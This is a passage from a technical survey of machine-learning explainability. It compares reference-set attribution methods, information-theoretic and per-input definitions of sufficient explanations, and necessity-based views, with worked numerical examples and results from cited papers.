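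5. An attribution method distributes this difference over the features of the input, while both sets stay fixed.

The score in step 4 is

s(x̃) = average over c in C of cos(f(x̃), f(c)) − average over d in F of cos(f(x̃), f(d))

Cosine similarity, written cos, is the inner product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1. It ranges from −1 to 1. Invented numbers for the dog photograph show why the foil set is useful:

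| Version of the photograph | Similarity to dog corpus | Similarity to foil set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Grass masked | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Dog masked | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Masking the grass makes the photograph less similar to the dog corpus, perhaps because many dog photographs were taken outdoors. It also reduces the similarity to the foils by the same amount, so the grass gets no importance. Without the foil set, the grass would have an importance of 0.10.

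Insertion and deletion tests add or remove features in order of importance and track how the score changes. Such tests confirmed that COCOA identifies features that matter to the corpus. COCOA also works across types of data. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, represents both in the same space, so a text can replace the corpus of photographs and COCOA can locate the object the text names.

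Because the cosine is an inner product of vectors rescaled to unit length, the input's average cosine similarity to the corpus equals the inner product of the rescaled input and the corpus's average rescaled vector. Two sets of a hundred photographs therefore affect the explanation only through the difference between their average rescaled vectors. A corpus whose members all agree on a feature gives the same explanation as one whose members vary widely around the same average.

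Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* that users do not know in practice which reference examples to select, and that the examples may introduce information irrelevant to the input. A model that already associates a picture with the word "cat" should not need a hundred pictures with cats and a hundred without. This objection is convincing for CLIP, but an encoder trained only on images cannot process the word "cat". Examples also let a user ask about content that is hard to name, such as what a group of unusual X-rays has in common.

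### Other ways to use references

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, take account of how much the references vary. Their method explains how an image differs from a reference group, so the group plays the part of a foil set. It gives each channel of a convolutional network's last layer a weight, then adds up the channels' activation maps with those weights to produce a heat map. The weights are

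w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

where z is the image's representation, μ is the average representation of the references, and the matrix S measures how much the references vary around that average. Suppose the image exceeds the average by 2 in each of two channels that vary independently, and the references' variation is 4 in one channel and 1 in the other. The weights are then 0.5 and 2. A difference counts for more in a channel where the references agree.

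On ImageNet photographs, DiffCAM located objects about as well as LayerCAM, the best competing method. With a ResNet-50 network, the overlap between the highlighted area and the object was 0.534 for DiffCAM and 0.535 for LayerCAM. But DiffCAM needs no class score and can compare an image with others of its own class. In handwritten zeros that a classifier had mistaken for other digits, it highlighted broken loops and stray marks that typical zeros lack.

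Other work improves the attribution step. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) passes a score back through an image model layer by layer, keeping the total constant so that the final importance values add up to the score. It applies the same rules to training objectives without labels and to image-text similarity in CLIP. For pairs of texts, the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes an extension of integrated gradients that attributes a similarity score to pairs of words, one from each text. This shows which part of the input matches which part of the reference. The exact version, whose values add up to the score, requires training the model further, while an approximate version works on existing models.

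One can also search for the reference examples instead of choosing them. Crabbé and van der Schaar rank training examples by how well their representations help to reconstruct the input's representation, and the highest-ranked examples share the input's label much more often than the lowest-ranked ones. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) traces a representation back to the training examples that influenced it most. Either list could serve as a reference set, but using the input to choose the references affects the mutual information, as explained below.

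### Sufficiency between two views

All these methods compute scores, but none defines when an explanation keeps everything the input shares with its references. Research on contrastive learning defines this for representations. Contrastive learning trains encoders on pairs of *views* of the same thing, such as two crops of a photograph or the picture and sound of a video, and uses each view as the other's label.

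*Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* sets out the definitions. Let V₁ and V₂ be the views, with a joint distribution p(v₁,v₂), and let Z₁ be a representation of V₁. Then Z₁ is sufficient for V₂ if

I(Z₁;V₂) = I(V₁;V₂)

A sufficient representation Z₁ of view V₁ is minimal if no other has a smaller I(Z₁;V₁). The paper adds that researchers usually assume a third property, I(Z₁;V₁|V₂) = 0, which means that the minimal representation contains only what the views share. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) extends the definitions to images with several captions each. A minimal sufficient representation of an image then depends on the caption. It would retain the lawn for the caption "a dog on a lawn" but not for "a brown dog".

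Replacing V₁ with the input X, V₂ with a reference set R and Z₁ with a feature subset X_S turns the equation into the definition of a sufficient explanation, I(X_S;R) = I(X;R). There seems to be no established definition of this kind for explanations based on a reference set, so the substitution is an inference from the two-view definitions. Some of the results carry over with it and some do not:

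| Statement | For a representation | For a feature subset |
|---|---|---|
| It shares no more with the reference than the whole input does | Follows from the data processing inequality | Follows from the chain rule; *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning* proves it for parts of a graph |
| If it is minimal and sufficient, it contains only shared information | Usually assumed | Can be false, as the coin tosses showed |
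| If it contains exactly the shared information, it omits the rest of what the input reveals about other questions | Stated as a theorem in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* | Inferred below |

The assumption in the middle row is much less plausible for subsets, because a subset can only include or exclude whole features. A patch of fur, for example, shows both a dog's breed and the lighting in the photograph.

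The last row concerns a further question T, such as whether the photograph was taken outdoors. Assume that the whole photograph determines the answer, and that X_S is a shared-only explanation, so that the reference determines X_S and X_S is sufficient. Because the reference determines X_S, the subset cannot carry more information about T than the reference does. Because X_S is sufficient, the reference is independent of the photograph once X_S is known, and hence independent of T too, so the reference cannot carry more information about T than the subset does. The two amounts are therefore equal:

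I(X_S;T) = I(R;T)

The whole photograph carries H(T) bits about the question, so the explanation loses H(T|R) of them. If the references show dogs against unrelated backgrounds, the explanation loses all information about whether the photograph was taken outdoors.

In contrastive learning, discarding information that isn't shared is a defect. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* gives the example of a video's picture and sound, which share enough information to identify a person but not enough to track an object. The paper proposes training representations to retain extra information about the input in case a later task needs it. For an explanation, the reference set is chosen in order to discard unshared information, which is useful as long as the references share the right content.

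### How inputs and reference sets are drawn together

The two-view definitions assume a joint distribution because contrastive learning trains on a large collection of pairs. A COCOA user has one photograph and one corpus. If the corpus would be the same for every photograph, R is a constant and its entropy is zero. Since I(X;R) cannot exceed H(R), the mutual information is also zero. Every subset is then sufficient, including the empty one, which is minimal.

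The definition therefore needs a rule for how inputs and reference sets occur together. Suppose a photograph has two features, an animal A (dog or cat) and a background B (lawn or sofa). Both are fair bits and independent of each other. Four rules give three different explanations:

| How the reference set depends on the photograph | I(X;R), bits | Minimal sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It is always the same set of dog photographs | 0 | Empty |
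| A coin flip picks a dog set or a cat set, whatever the photograph shows | 0 | Empty |
| It shows the same animal, on unrelated backgrounds | 1 | {A} |
| It shows the same animal on the same background | 2 | {A, B} |

In the coin-flip case the reference set has entropy, but the photograph provides no information about which set it will be. The two have mutual information only if the reference set varies with the input.

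A COCOA user probably follows something like the rule that yields {A}. If they see a dog, they collect photographs of dogs, and if they had seen a cat, they would have collected photographs of cats. I(X;R) therefore depends on which corpora they would have chosen for other photographs, and we can't infer this from the one corpus they did choose. Two users with the same photograph and the same corpus can have different minimal sufficient explanations if they would have chosen differently for other photographs.

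An automatic rule makes these choices explicit, but it can bring in unwanted content. Suppose a program always picks the images from a fixed collection whose representations are closest to the input's. The input then determines the reference set, so I(X;R) equals H(R). A sufficient subset therefore has to determine which images the program picks. If the lawn affects the choice, the explanation has to include features that reveal the lawn.

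The number of references also affects how much of an explanation is left over. Suppose each reference shows the same animal as the photograph with a probability of 89%, independently of the others, and the backgrounds are unrelated. Then I(X;R) is 0.5 bits with one reference and 0.84 bits with three. In both cases {A} is the minimal sufficient explanation, because the photograph is related to the references only through its animal. With three references instead of one, the leftover H(A|R) falls from 0.5 bits to 0.16 bits, so {A} comes closer to being a shared-only explanation while containing the same features.

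### From mutual information to a similarity score

Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, come close to the definition by shared information, with a caption as the reference. Their method, M2IB, inserts a bottleneck into CLIP's image encoder. Each component of an intermediate layer gets a gate between 0 and 1. An open gate leaves the component as it is, and a closed one replaces it with random noise. With Z for the gated layer, X for the image and E for the caption's representation, the gates should maximise

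I(Z;E) − β I(Z;X)

A second bottleneck does the same for the text. Wang and colleagues draw images and captions as matched pairs from a dataset, so the joint distribution is explicit. They report that M2IB outperforms methods based on gradients, masking and attention on four collections of images and captions, including chest X-rays with radiologists' descriptions.

Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so M2IB approximates both. To approximate the shared information, it treats the caption's representation as following a bell curve of fixed width around a prediction made from the gated image. When the vectors have length 1, the log probability of the caption's representation is a constant plus its cosine similarity to the prediction. Maximising the approximate information therefore means maximising the average similarity.

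This derivation also shows that the similarity score, like the L2X objective, omits the entropy of the reference, here H(E). The omission doesn't affect the ranking of gates, but it matters when measuring information in bits. Each image also has its own gates, which are optimised using only that image and its caption, although the mutual information depends on all the pairs.

Zhu and colleagues criticise M2IB because its random noise makes the results vary from run to run, the results depend heavily on the choice of β, and the importance values cannot be negative. In one of their examples, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the subject is a dog. Their alternative, NIB, removes the noise and the parameter β. They report that NIB improves on earlier methods by an average of 9% for explanations of images and 58.83% for explanations of text.

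COCOA's score is further from mutual information than M2IB's objective, because it does not start from a joint distribution at all. Several differences follow directly from the definitions:

- Mutual information is never negative. COCOA's score is negative whenever the input resembles the foils more than the corpus.
- Removing features can't increase a fixed subset's information about the reference, but it can increase the score. Covering up a cat that sits next to the dog might do so.
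- Mutual information does not change if one adds the same vector to every representation. Cosine similarity does. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but after adding (3, 3) to both, it is 0.96.
- An encoder that gave every image the same vector would produce a similarity of 1 for every pair, though its representations would carry no information.

For encoders trained contrastively, similarity is still connected to mutual information. InfoNCE, a common training objective, maximises a lower bound on mutual information, and the similarity of two inputs then models their *pointwise* mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more likely the pair is than it would be by chance. Mutual information is the average of these pointwise values over all pairs. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) points out that the match is poor at the extremes, because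 pointwise mutual information has no lower limit for inputs that never occur together, while cosine similarity stops at −1. Yet encoders trained with cosine similarity perform better than those trained with the unbounded inner product. The paper concludes that mutual information does not explain why contrastive learning works.

A high COCOA score is evidence that a region resembles the corpus in the encoder's representation space. The score does not use the joint distribution that determines whether the region is sufficient.

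### When information about a representation is information about a label

An explanation of a representation would be more useful if it also showed what matters for a label that the encoder never saw. *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning* gives conditions for this. Its inputs are graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and its explanations are subgraphs. Let G be the graph, Z its representation, Y the unseen label and S the subgraph. The theorem assumes that once G is known, S is independent of Y and Z. It has three parts:

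- If Z is sufficient for Y, meaning I(G;Y|Z) = 0, then I(S;Z) ≥ I(S;Y).
- If Z is necessary for Y, meaning I(G;Z|Y) = 0, then I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;Y).
- If Z is both sufficient and necessary, then I(S;Z) = I(S;Y).

The proof is short. Applying the chain rule to the information S carries about Y and Z together, in either order, gives

I(S;Z) − I(S;Y) = I(S;Z|Y) − I(S;Y|Z)

Since S comes from G, it cannot carry more information than G, even when Y or Z is already known. Therefore, if Z is sufficient, I(S;Y|Z) is zero and the difference cannot be negative. If Z is necessary, I(S;Z|Y) is zero and the difference cannot be positive.

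Equality is a demanding condition for an encoder trained without labels. For a deterministic encoder, I(G;Z|Y) equals H(Z|Y), so a representation is necessary exactly when the label determines it, which requires every graph with the same label to have the same vector. Real encoders retain far more information than that, so only the inequality for sufficient representations applies. That inequality still allows an explanation to be informative about structure that is irrelevant to the label. For example, if Z records eight bits of irrelevant structure and one bit that determines the label, a subgraph showing only the irrelevant structure carries eight bits about Z and none about Y.

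A subgraph that keeps *all* the information about Z avoids this problem. If the encoder is deterministic, such a subgraph determines Z, so it carries at least as much information about the label Y as Z does. If Z is also sufficient for Y, the subgraph carries all the information the graph contains about Y. This argument goes slightly beyond the published theorem, and it doesn't cover a short explanation that keeps only most of the information about Z.

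The proof does not require Z to be a representation, so a reference set R can replace it. In the example with three imperfect references, the label is the animal, A. The references share only the animal with the photograph, so they are necessary for A but not sufficient. The theorem gives I(X_S;R) ≤ I(X_S;A). For the subset {A}, the left side is 0.84 bits and the right side is 1 bit. If every reference instead showed the same animal and background as the photograph, the references would be sufficient for A but not necessary. The background alone would then carry 1 bit of information about the references and none about the animal.

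The paper's explanation method, USIB, applies the information bottleneck to subgraphs by maximising I(S;Z) − β I(S;G). The paper tests USIB on 3,000 artificial graphs, each a random network with a small house, cycle or grid attached, and measures the share of the attached shape's edges that rank among the top five. For an encoder called InfoGraph, USIB found 27.2% of these edges, compared with 18.7% for the best other method that used no labels and 26.5% for the best method that used them. On three collections of real molecules and proteins, the measure was how well a classifier could label the graphs from the selected edges. USIB's advantage over the other label-free methods was much smaller there, with scores 1% to 4% higher.

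The quality of the encoder affected the explanations, as the theorem would suggest. USIB's explanations of an untrained InfoGraph mostly highlighted the random network, and after training they shifted to the attached houses. Across encoders and datasets, when a representation allowed more accurate classification, its explanations tended to as well. But classifiers performed well on the artificial graphs with only 30% of the edges, which often left the attached shape incomplete. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the nodes' own features duplicate some of the information in the edges.

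## The view that sufficiency must hold for each input, not on average

Mutual information is an average over all the inputs a model might receive, even when a selector picks different features for each one. But someone whose loan application was refused by a model wants to know why it refused that particular application. Researchers in formal explainability, which seeks explanations with mathematical guarantees, therefore define sufficiency for each input separately. On this view, an explanation of the refusal should list facts about the applicant that would have led to refusal whatever else the application had said.

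### Forcing the output

Let f be the model and x the input to explain. A subset S is an **abductive explanation** of f(x), or a *sufficient reason*, if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z with z_S = x_S

The idea comes from logic. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) builds on prime implicants, which are sets of conditions that together make a formula true, none of which can be dropped. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reserves the term "abductive explanation" for subsets with no removable feature, and calls a subset that merely meets the condition above a *weak* abductive explanation.

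This definition uses no probabilities, so every combination of the other features counts, however unlikely. It also rules out encoding, because if the visible values alone determine the output, the choice of positions adds no information about it.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, relax the guarantee. They call S a δ-relevant set if

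P( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

Here z is a random input, which some papers draw uniformly and others draw from a model of the data. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) connects this condition to information theory. For a yes-or-no output, S is δ-relevant exactly when its distortion, which measures how much the output changes when the other features vary, is at most (1 − δ)/2. Finding the smallest such set then means describing the input as briefly as possible within a permitted error, with length counted in features instead of bits.

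Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, illustrate the difference with an approved loan. It might take six conditions to guarantee the approval, including citizenship, income and years in employment. Two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income, might be enough if one accepts that 2% of applicants who meet both are refused.

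### What the average hides

Suppose a model computes Y = X₁ OR X₂ from two independent fair bits. For the input (1,0), fixing X₁ = 1 guarantees Y = 1, so {1} is an abductive explanation. Over all inputs, however, X₁ provides only 0.311 of the 0.811 bits of entropy in Y, and the only sufficient subset in the information-theoretic sense is {1,2}.

The table gives the probability that the output stays the same when only the features in S are fixed.

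| Subset S | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | (0,0) | Average | I(X_S;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.311 |
| {2} | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.311 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.811 |

The 0.311 bits is an average over very different cases. When X₁ is 1, learning it removes all 0.415 bits of surprise in the output. For the input (0,0), it removes 1 bit. For (0,1), it adds 0.585 bits, because seeing X₁ = 0 makes the actual output less likely.

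Averages can also make a subset look better than it is. Suppose a lender's model approves an application if the income is adequate and there is no fraud alert. Half of all applicants have an adequate income, and one in a thousand, independently, has an alert. Income alone then carries 0.994 of the 1.000 bits in the decision. But the model refuses an applicant who has both an adequate income and an alert, although it approves 99.9% of people with the same income. For this applicant, income alone preserves the output with a probability of only 0.1%. The alert is enough to force the refusal, but on average it carries only 0.001 bits about the decision.

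Choosing features separately for each input helps only in part. For this applicant, an ideal L2X selector limited to one feature would choose the alert, because it makes the output certain. But such applicants make up one in 2,000, and choosing income for them instead would raise the average message length by only 0.005 bits, so training would do little to correct this error.

The two views agree when a fixed subset of features is exactly sufficient. The subset then determines a deterministic model's output for every input with positive probability, so sufficiency holds for each of those inputs as well as on average. The views differ when a subset is only nearly sufficient, or when an individual needs fewer features than the population does.

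### Keeping the model's confidence

A model that gives an approval a probability of 0.51 makes the same decision as one that gives it 0.99. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, object that the probability of keeping the decision ignores this difference. They use the **expected prediction** instead:

EP(x_S) = E[ g(z) | z_S = x_S ]

Here g(z) is the probability that the model assigns to the positive class, and the average is over realistic values of the other features. For an input that the model classifies as positive, a sufficient explanation is a subset of at most k features with the highest expected prediction. If several subsets tie, the method picks the one whose values are most likely to occur together.

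A high expected prediction also gives a guarantee about the decision. If the model decides "yes" at a threshold T, and g cannot exceed U once the subset is fixed, then

P(same decision) > (EP − T)/(U − T)

This holds because completions that change the decision contribute less than T to the average and the others contribute at most U. With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an expected prediction of 0.95, the decision stays the same with probability above 90%.

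As a side effect of its definition, the criterion can favour a subset of the input over the whole input. Suppose a model gives an application a 0.6 probability of approval because a good income outweighs large debts, and gives applicants with that income 0.9 on average. The income alone then scores higher than the full application, so the explanation omits the debts and makes the model look more confident than it was.

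### Which search problems are tractable

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) compare *local* sufficiency, which concerns one input, with *global* sufficiency, which requires only that the probability of keeping the output is at least δ on average over inputs. They prove that adding a feature never lowers the global value, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The local value can fall, as in the OR example, where showing X₂ for the input (1,0) lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5 while the average column never decreases.

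For a model with two outputs, revealing another feature cannot lower the average probability that two inputs sharing the visible features get the same output. If p is the probability of output 1 given the visible features, two inputs that share those features get the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Revealing another feature splits each group of inputs into smaller ones whose values of p average to the old value. Since p² + (1 − p)² is a convex function of p, its average cannot fall. Mutual information never falls for the same reason, with negative entropy as the convex function. Global sufficiency is therefore close to the averaging view of explanations, even though it comes from the formal literature.

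This property determines whether the greedy deletion described earlier still works when a subset only needs a value of at least δ. Greedy deletion always ends at a subset-minimal explanation for the global value, but it can stop too early for the local value. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent bits match, and each bit is 1 in 90% of inputs. For the input (0,0), both bits together give a value of 1, either alone gives 0.1, and the empty set gives 0.82. With δ = 0.8, greedy deletion keeps both bits, although the empty set meets the requirement.

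The example also shows a weakness of the probabilistic definition. If a model gives nearly everyone the same output, the empty set can count as a sufficient explanation of that output for each of them.

The results on computing time follow the same division:

| Task | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Find a subset-minimal explanation of a decision tree, with independent features | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
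| Find a subset-minimal explanation of a neural network, with a fixed dataset as the distribution | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Approximate the smallest explanation of a neural network, with a fixed dataset and independent features | Within a constant factor, which depends on the dataset and the model | No bounded factor in polynomial time, unless P = NP |

Wäldchen and colleagues showed that, for a single input, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete when δ is at least ½ but below 1. The problem is hard because there are exponentially many subsets to consider, and checking even one means counting how many ways of filling in the other features keep the output the same. Sampling makes the counting easier, but not the search. Even with approximate probabilities, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest,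 for d features and any positive α, unless P = NP. Returning all the features already guarantees a factor of d.

In a fixed dataset, if only one photograph has a given combination of visible pixels, those pixels count as perfectly sufficient for it, because no other photograph has the same pixels and a different prediction. This limits the positive results for fixed datasets. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, instead assume that features are independent and that every combination is possible, and they query the model on inputs of their choosing. They prove that one can still find, with high probability, a global explanation within a chosen margin of the best one of its size. This takes time polynomial in the number of input features but exponential in the size of the explanation.

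Their method first estimates which combinations of features have a large joint effect on the output, then searches only among those features. This avoids a problem with greedy *addition*, which starts with no features and adds the most useful one at each step. When features are independent, a feature's contribution can only grow as others join it, so the first member of an important group may look useless. In one test, a single feature sometimes determined the output, and a group of other features determined it in all remaining cases, but only when the whole group was known. The new method found the complete set in all 40 runs. In 28 of the 30 runs with at least three features, greedy addition chose the single feature and stopped.

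On nine real datasets, the new method had a small advantage over greedy addition. It found the best subset in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for greedy addition, but greedy addition's error was never more than 0.018 above the best. Greedy addition took a fraction of a second for five features, while the new method took 4 to 41 minutes on the five datasets with published times.

Being easier to find does not make a global explanation useful to an individual. For a model of German credit decisions, the best three features were whether the applicant had a checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether savings were below 100. Two applicants who match on all three get different decisions 24.7% of the time. An applicant cannot learn from this average how reliable the explanation is for their own answers.

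### How large certified explanations are

Guarantees for single inputs are possible if the model has a convenient structure. Additive networks, described earlier, are one case, but they cannot represent interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that allowing interactions among even a fixed number of features makes finding the smallest explanation as hard as it is for general neural networks. The problem becomes manageable again if features interact only within small, separate groups. On each of nine tabular datasets, the paper's method for this case found smaller explanations on average than greedy deletion. On German credit data, it needed 31% of the features, while greedy deletion in a fixed order needed 66%.

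A stricter condition, *strong sufficiency*, has been proposed for models with more complex interactions. It tests each part of the model with the hidden feature value that is worst for that part, even if two parts then use different values for the same feature. An explanation that passes this test also holds for every real input. However, the condition rejects some valid explanations because they fail on contradictory inputs that could not exist.

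Certified explanations of image models remain large. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search for them by using bounds on the combined effect of irrelevant pixels to discard many at once. For two networks that read 784-pixel images of digits, the final explanations averaged 224 and 114 pixels, and the guarantees covered only changes of up to 0.05 in the other pixels.

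### Training networks to explain themselves

One can also train the network so that short sufficient explanations exist. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) describes one such method, *sufficient subset training*. The network gets a second output that scores every feature between 0 and 1, and features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The network processes each training input twice, first in full and then with the unselected features changed. The loss penalises wrong predictions, disagreement between the two passes and high feature scores.

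For the image tasks below, an attack searched for small changes to the unselected pixels that would alter the prediction. For the text tasks, the unselected words were replaced with either a neutral mask symbol or random words. "Faithful" is the share of test inputs whose prediction did not change.

| Task | Unselected features | Features kept | Faithful | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
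| MNIST digits | Attack | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Attack | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet photographs | Attack | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.70 |
| IMDB film reviews | Mask symbol | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
| IMDB film reviews | Random words | 49.70% | 95.67% | −0.87 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Mask symbol | 39.00% | 95.88% | −0.32 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Random words | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61 |

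A network trained to explain itself produces the explanation along with the prediction, in about a ten-thousandth of a second for ImageNet. Three methods that explain an ordinary network after training took two to four and a half minutes on ImageNet. One of them, Anchors, kept 20.29% of the pixels and was faithful for 88.94% of inputs. The self-explaining network's explanations were much shorter than those from Anchors but less reliable. Training such a network takes at least twice the usual computation.

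These results do not provide the guarantee that motivated the per-input definition. The loss is averaged over training inputs, and on ImageNet the explanation failed for almost one photograph in five. The other explanations may also fail, because an attack can't prove that no change would alter the prediction. The network was also trained to have short explanations, so they reveal little about how an ordinary network classifies the same images.

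### The reply from the averaging view

Defenders of averages can point out that exact explanations can be large. On census data with 11 features, Wang and colleagues found that explanations needed 39% of the features on average to guarantee the decision. With 18%, the decision still held with an average probability of 0.95. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research in which people could handle only four or five interacting variables at once. By that standard, a person can't reason about a guarantee that takes 114 pixels.

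A second objection is that exact guarantees protect against inputs that never occur. In the four-bit photograph described earlier, X₁ and X₂ show two patches of the same object and always agree. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if both are 1. In the information-theoretic sense, {1} is sufficient because X₁ determines X₂. The abductive explanation of an output of 1 must include both, to rule out a photograph in which only one patch shows the object. This is unnecessary for ordinary photographs, but it matters if someone might tamper with the image or if the model will later see pictures in which the patches can differ.

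Both objections concern how many completions of an input a guarantee should cover, and neither justifies averaging over different people. Expected prediction avoids averaging over people by fixing the applicant's visible values and averaging only over realistic values of the rest. For the applicant with the fraud alert, it selects only the alert, which also happens to force the refusal. Averaging over applicants is appropriate when, for example, a regulator wants to know which facts usually decide the lender's cases.

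## The view that keeping information is not enough to explain

Under the views described so far, a subset is sufficient if it is enough to preserve or predict the output. Some researchers object that a subset can pass this test without having played any part in producing the output. In the four-bit photograph described earlier, X₁ and X₂ show two patches of the same object and are always equal. Suppose the model reads only X₁ and outputs its value. X₂ then carries all the information about the output, so {2} is a minimal sufficient explanation, although the model never uses X₂.

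Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Beyond Sufficiency*. During a heart attack, one segment of an electrocardiogram often rises in some of the recorded signals and falls in the opposing ones. A model may learn to rely mainly on the rise. The fall usually accompanies the rise, so either pattern is enough to predict the model's output, but only masking the rise changes that output. Such correlations may also disappear in new data, and an explanation that points to the fall would then be misleading.

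On this view, an explanation must also show what the output depends on. The subset must therefore meet a second requirement, **necessity**, which means that removing or altering it changes the output.

### Measuring necessity

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, define both requirements for a single input x. Let f_S(x) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and random values replace the others. Let f_rest(x) be the average output when random values replace S instead, and let the baseline, f_∅(x), be the average when they replace everything. Then S is

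ε-sufficient if |f(x) − f_S(x)| ≤ ε

ε-necessary if |f_rest(x) − f_∅(x)| ≤ ε

A sufficient subset of features gives nearly the original output on its own. Removing a necessary subset leaves features that give nearly the same output as no features at all.

The results depend on where the random values come from. The table shows the average output for a photograph with X₁ = X₂ = 1 when the model reads only X₁. The baseline is 0.5. "Matched" values preserve the correlation between the two patches, and "independent" values do not.

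| Subset S | Only S kept, matched | S removed, matched | Only S kept, independent | S removed, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With matched values, {1} and {2} give identical results, and neither is necessary. With independent values, {1} passes both the sufficiency and necessity tests, while {2} fails both. The tests therefore distinguish the feature the model uses from its unused copy only when the correlation is broken, and a sufficiency test that breaks it can do this without a necessity test.

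When a model uses several features and each is enough by itself, a test of necessity can find features that a test of sufficiency misses. Bharti and colleagues applied both tests to a network that detects brain haemorrhages in CT scans. The sufficient regions covered one or two of the haemorrhages in a scan but never all of them, while the necessary regions covered at least part of every one. In one scan, masking the whole necessary region lowered the output to about 0.64, which is also the network's output for the average image. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the network would still report a haemorrhage, so removing a region that is necessary in this sense may not change the decision.

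In photographs of faces, the sufficient region for the label "smiling" was the smile, and the necessary region also included the dimples and eyes. When a generative model redrew only the smile to fit the rest of the face, it drew another smile. When it redrew the whole necessary region, half of the faces no longer smiled. Because the model matched the redrawn parts to the visible ones, this shows that dimples and eyes reveal a smile, but not that the classifier uses them.

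To combine the two requirements, Bharti and colleagues look for a subset of limited size that minimises

α |f(x) − f_S(x)| + (1 − α) |f_rest(x) − f_∅(x)|

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of sufficiency relative to necessity. If the total is ε, the subset is ε/α-sufficient and ε/(1 − α)-necessary. For example, with α = 0.5 and a total of 0.05, each difference is at most 0.1. When Bharti and colleagues selected three of the ten features in US income data, the selection changed steadily as they raised α.

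### Where sufficient and necessary subsets overlap

Bharti and colleagues also prove that a sufficient subset and a necessary subset must share a feature under certain conditions. Suppose that A is ε-sufficient and remains so when features are added to it, that B is ε-necessary, and that the output differs from the baseline by more than 2ε. If A and B shared no feature, removing B would leave all of A in place, so the output would stay within ε of its original value. Because B is necessary, the output would also be within ε of the baseline, which is impossible when the original value and the baseline are more than 2ε apart. If B also remains necessary when features are added to it, the union of A and B is both ε-sufficient and ε-necessary.

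Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, reach a similar result from the theory of causation. Their causal model has one variable for each pixel, which is either visible or masked, and one for whether the image keeps its original label. They define three kinds of explanation, each of which must contain no smaller set that would do:

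- A *sufficient explanation* is a set of pixels that produces the original label when all the others are masked.
- A *necessary explanation* is a set of pixels whose masking changes the label when all the others are visible.
- A *complete explanation* is a set of pixels that does both.

If the first condition has to hold for every possible value of the other features, it becomes the definition of an abductive explanation. Unlike the necessity requirement above, the one here requires only that the label change, not that the output fall to the baseline. For instance, masking the muzzle of a colobus monkey changed the label to "guenon", another monkey, though most of what the animal was could still be seen from the remaining pixels.

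Sufficient and necessary explanations in this sense can be disjoint, because showing more of an image can change its label. A network labelled one whole photograph "ladybug", and part of the photograph was enough for that label, but adding a few more pixels to that part changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Kelly and Chockler prove that the two kinds of explanation always overlap if revealing more pixels never undoes the label, or if the sufficient explanation keeps the label whichever other pixels are masked. If they were disjoint, one could show the sufficient set and mask the necessary one, and the label would have to both stay and change. Under the same conditions, any two complete explanations overlap, because each contains a sufficient and a necessary explanation.

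Finding these explanations exactly is intractable, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them with a greedy search. Across three networks and three collections of photographs, sufficient explanations averaged about 4% of the image. Complete explanations that also matched the network's original confidence covered about 53%. For a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels produced the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image.

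### Removing unnecessary parts of a time series

The computer scientist Judea Pearl expressed both requirements as a single probability. For a subset of an input, the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is

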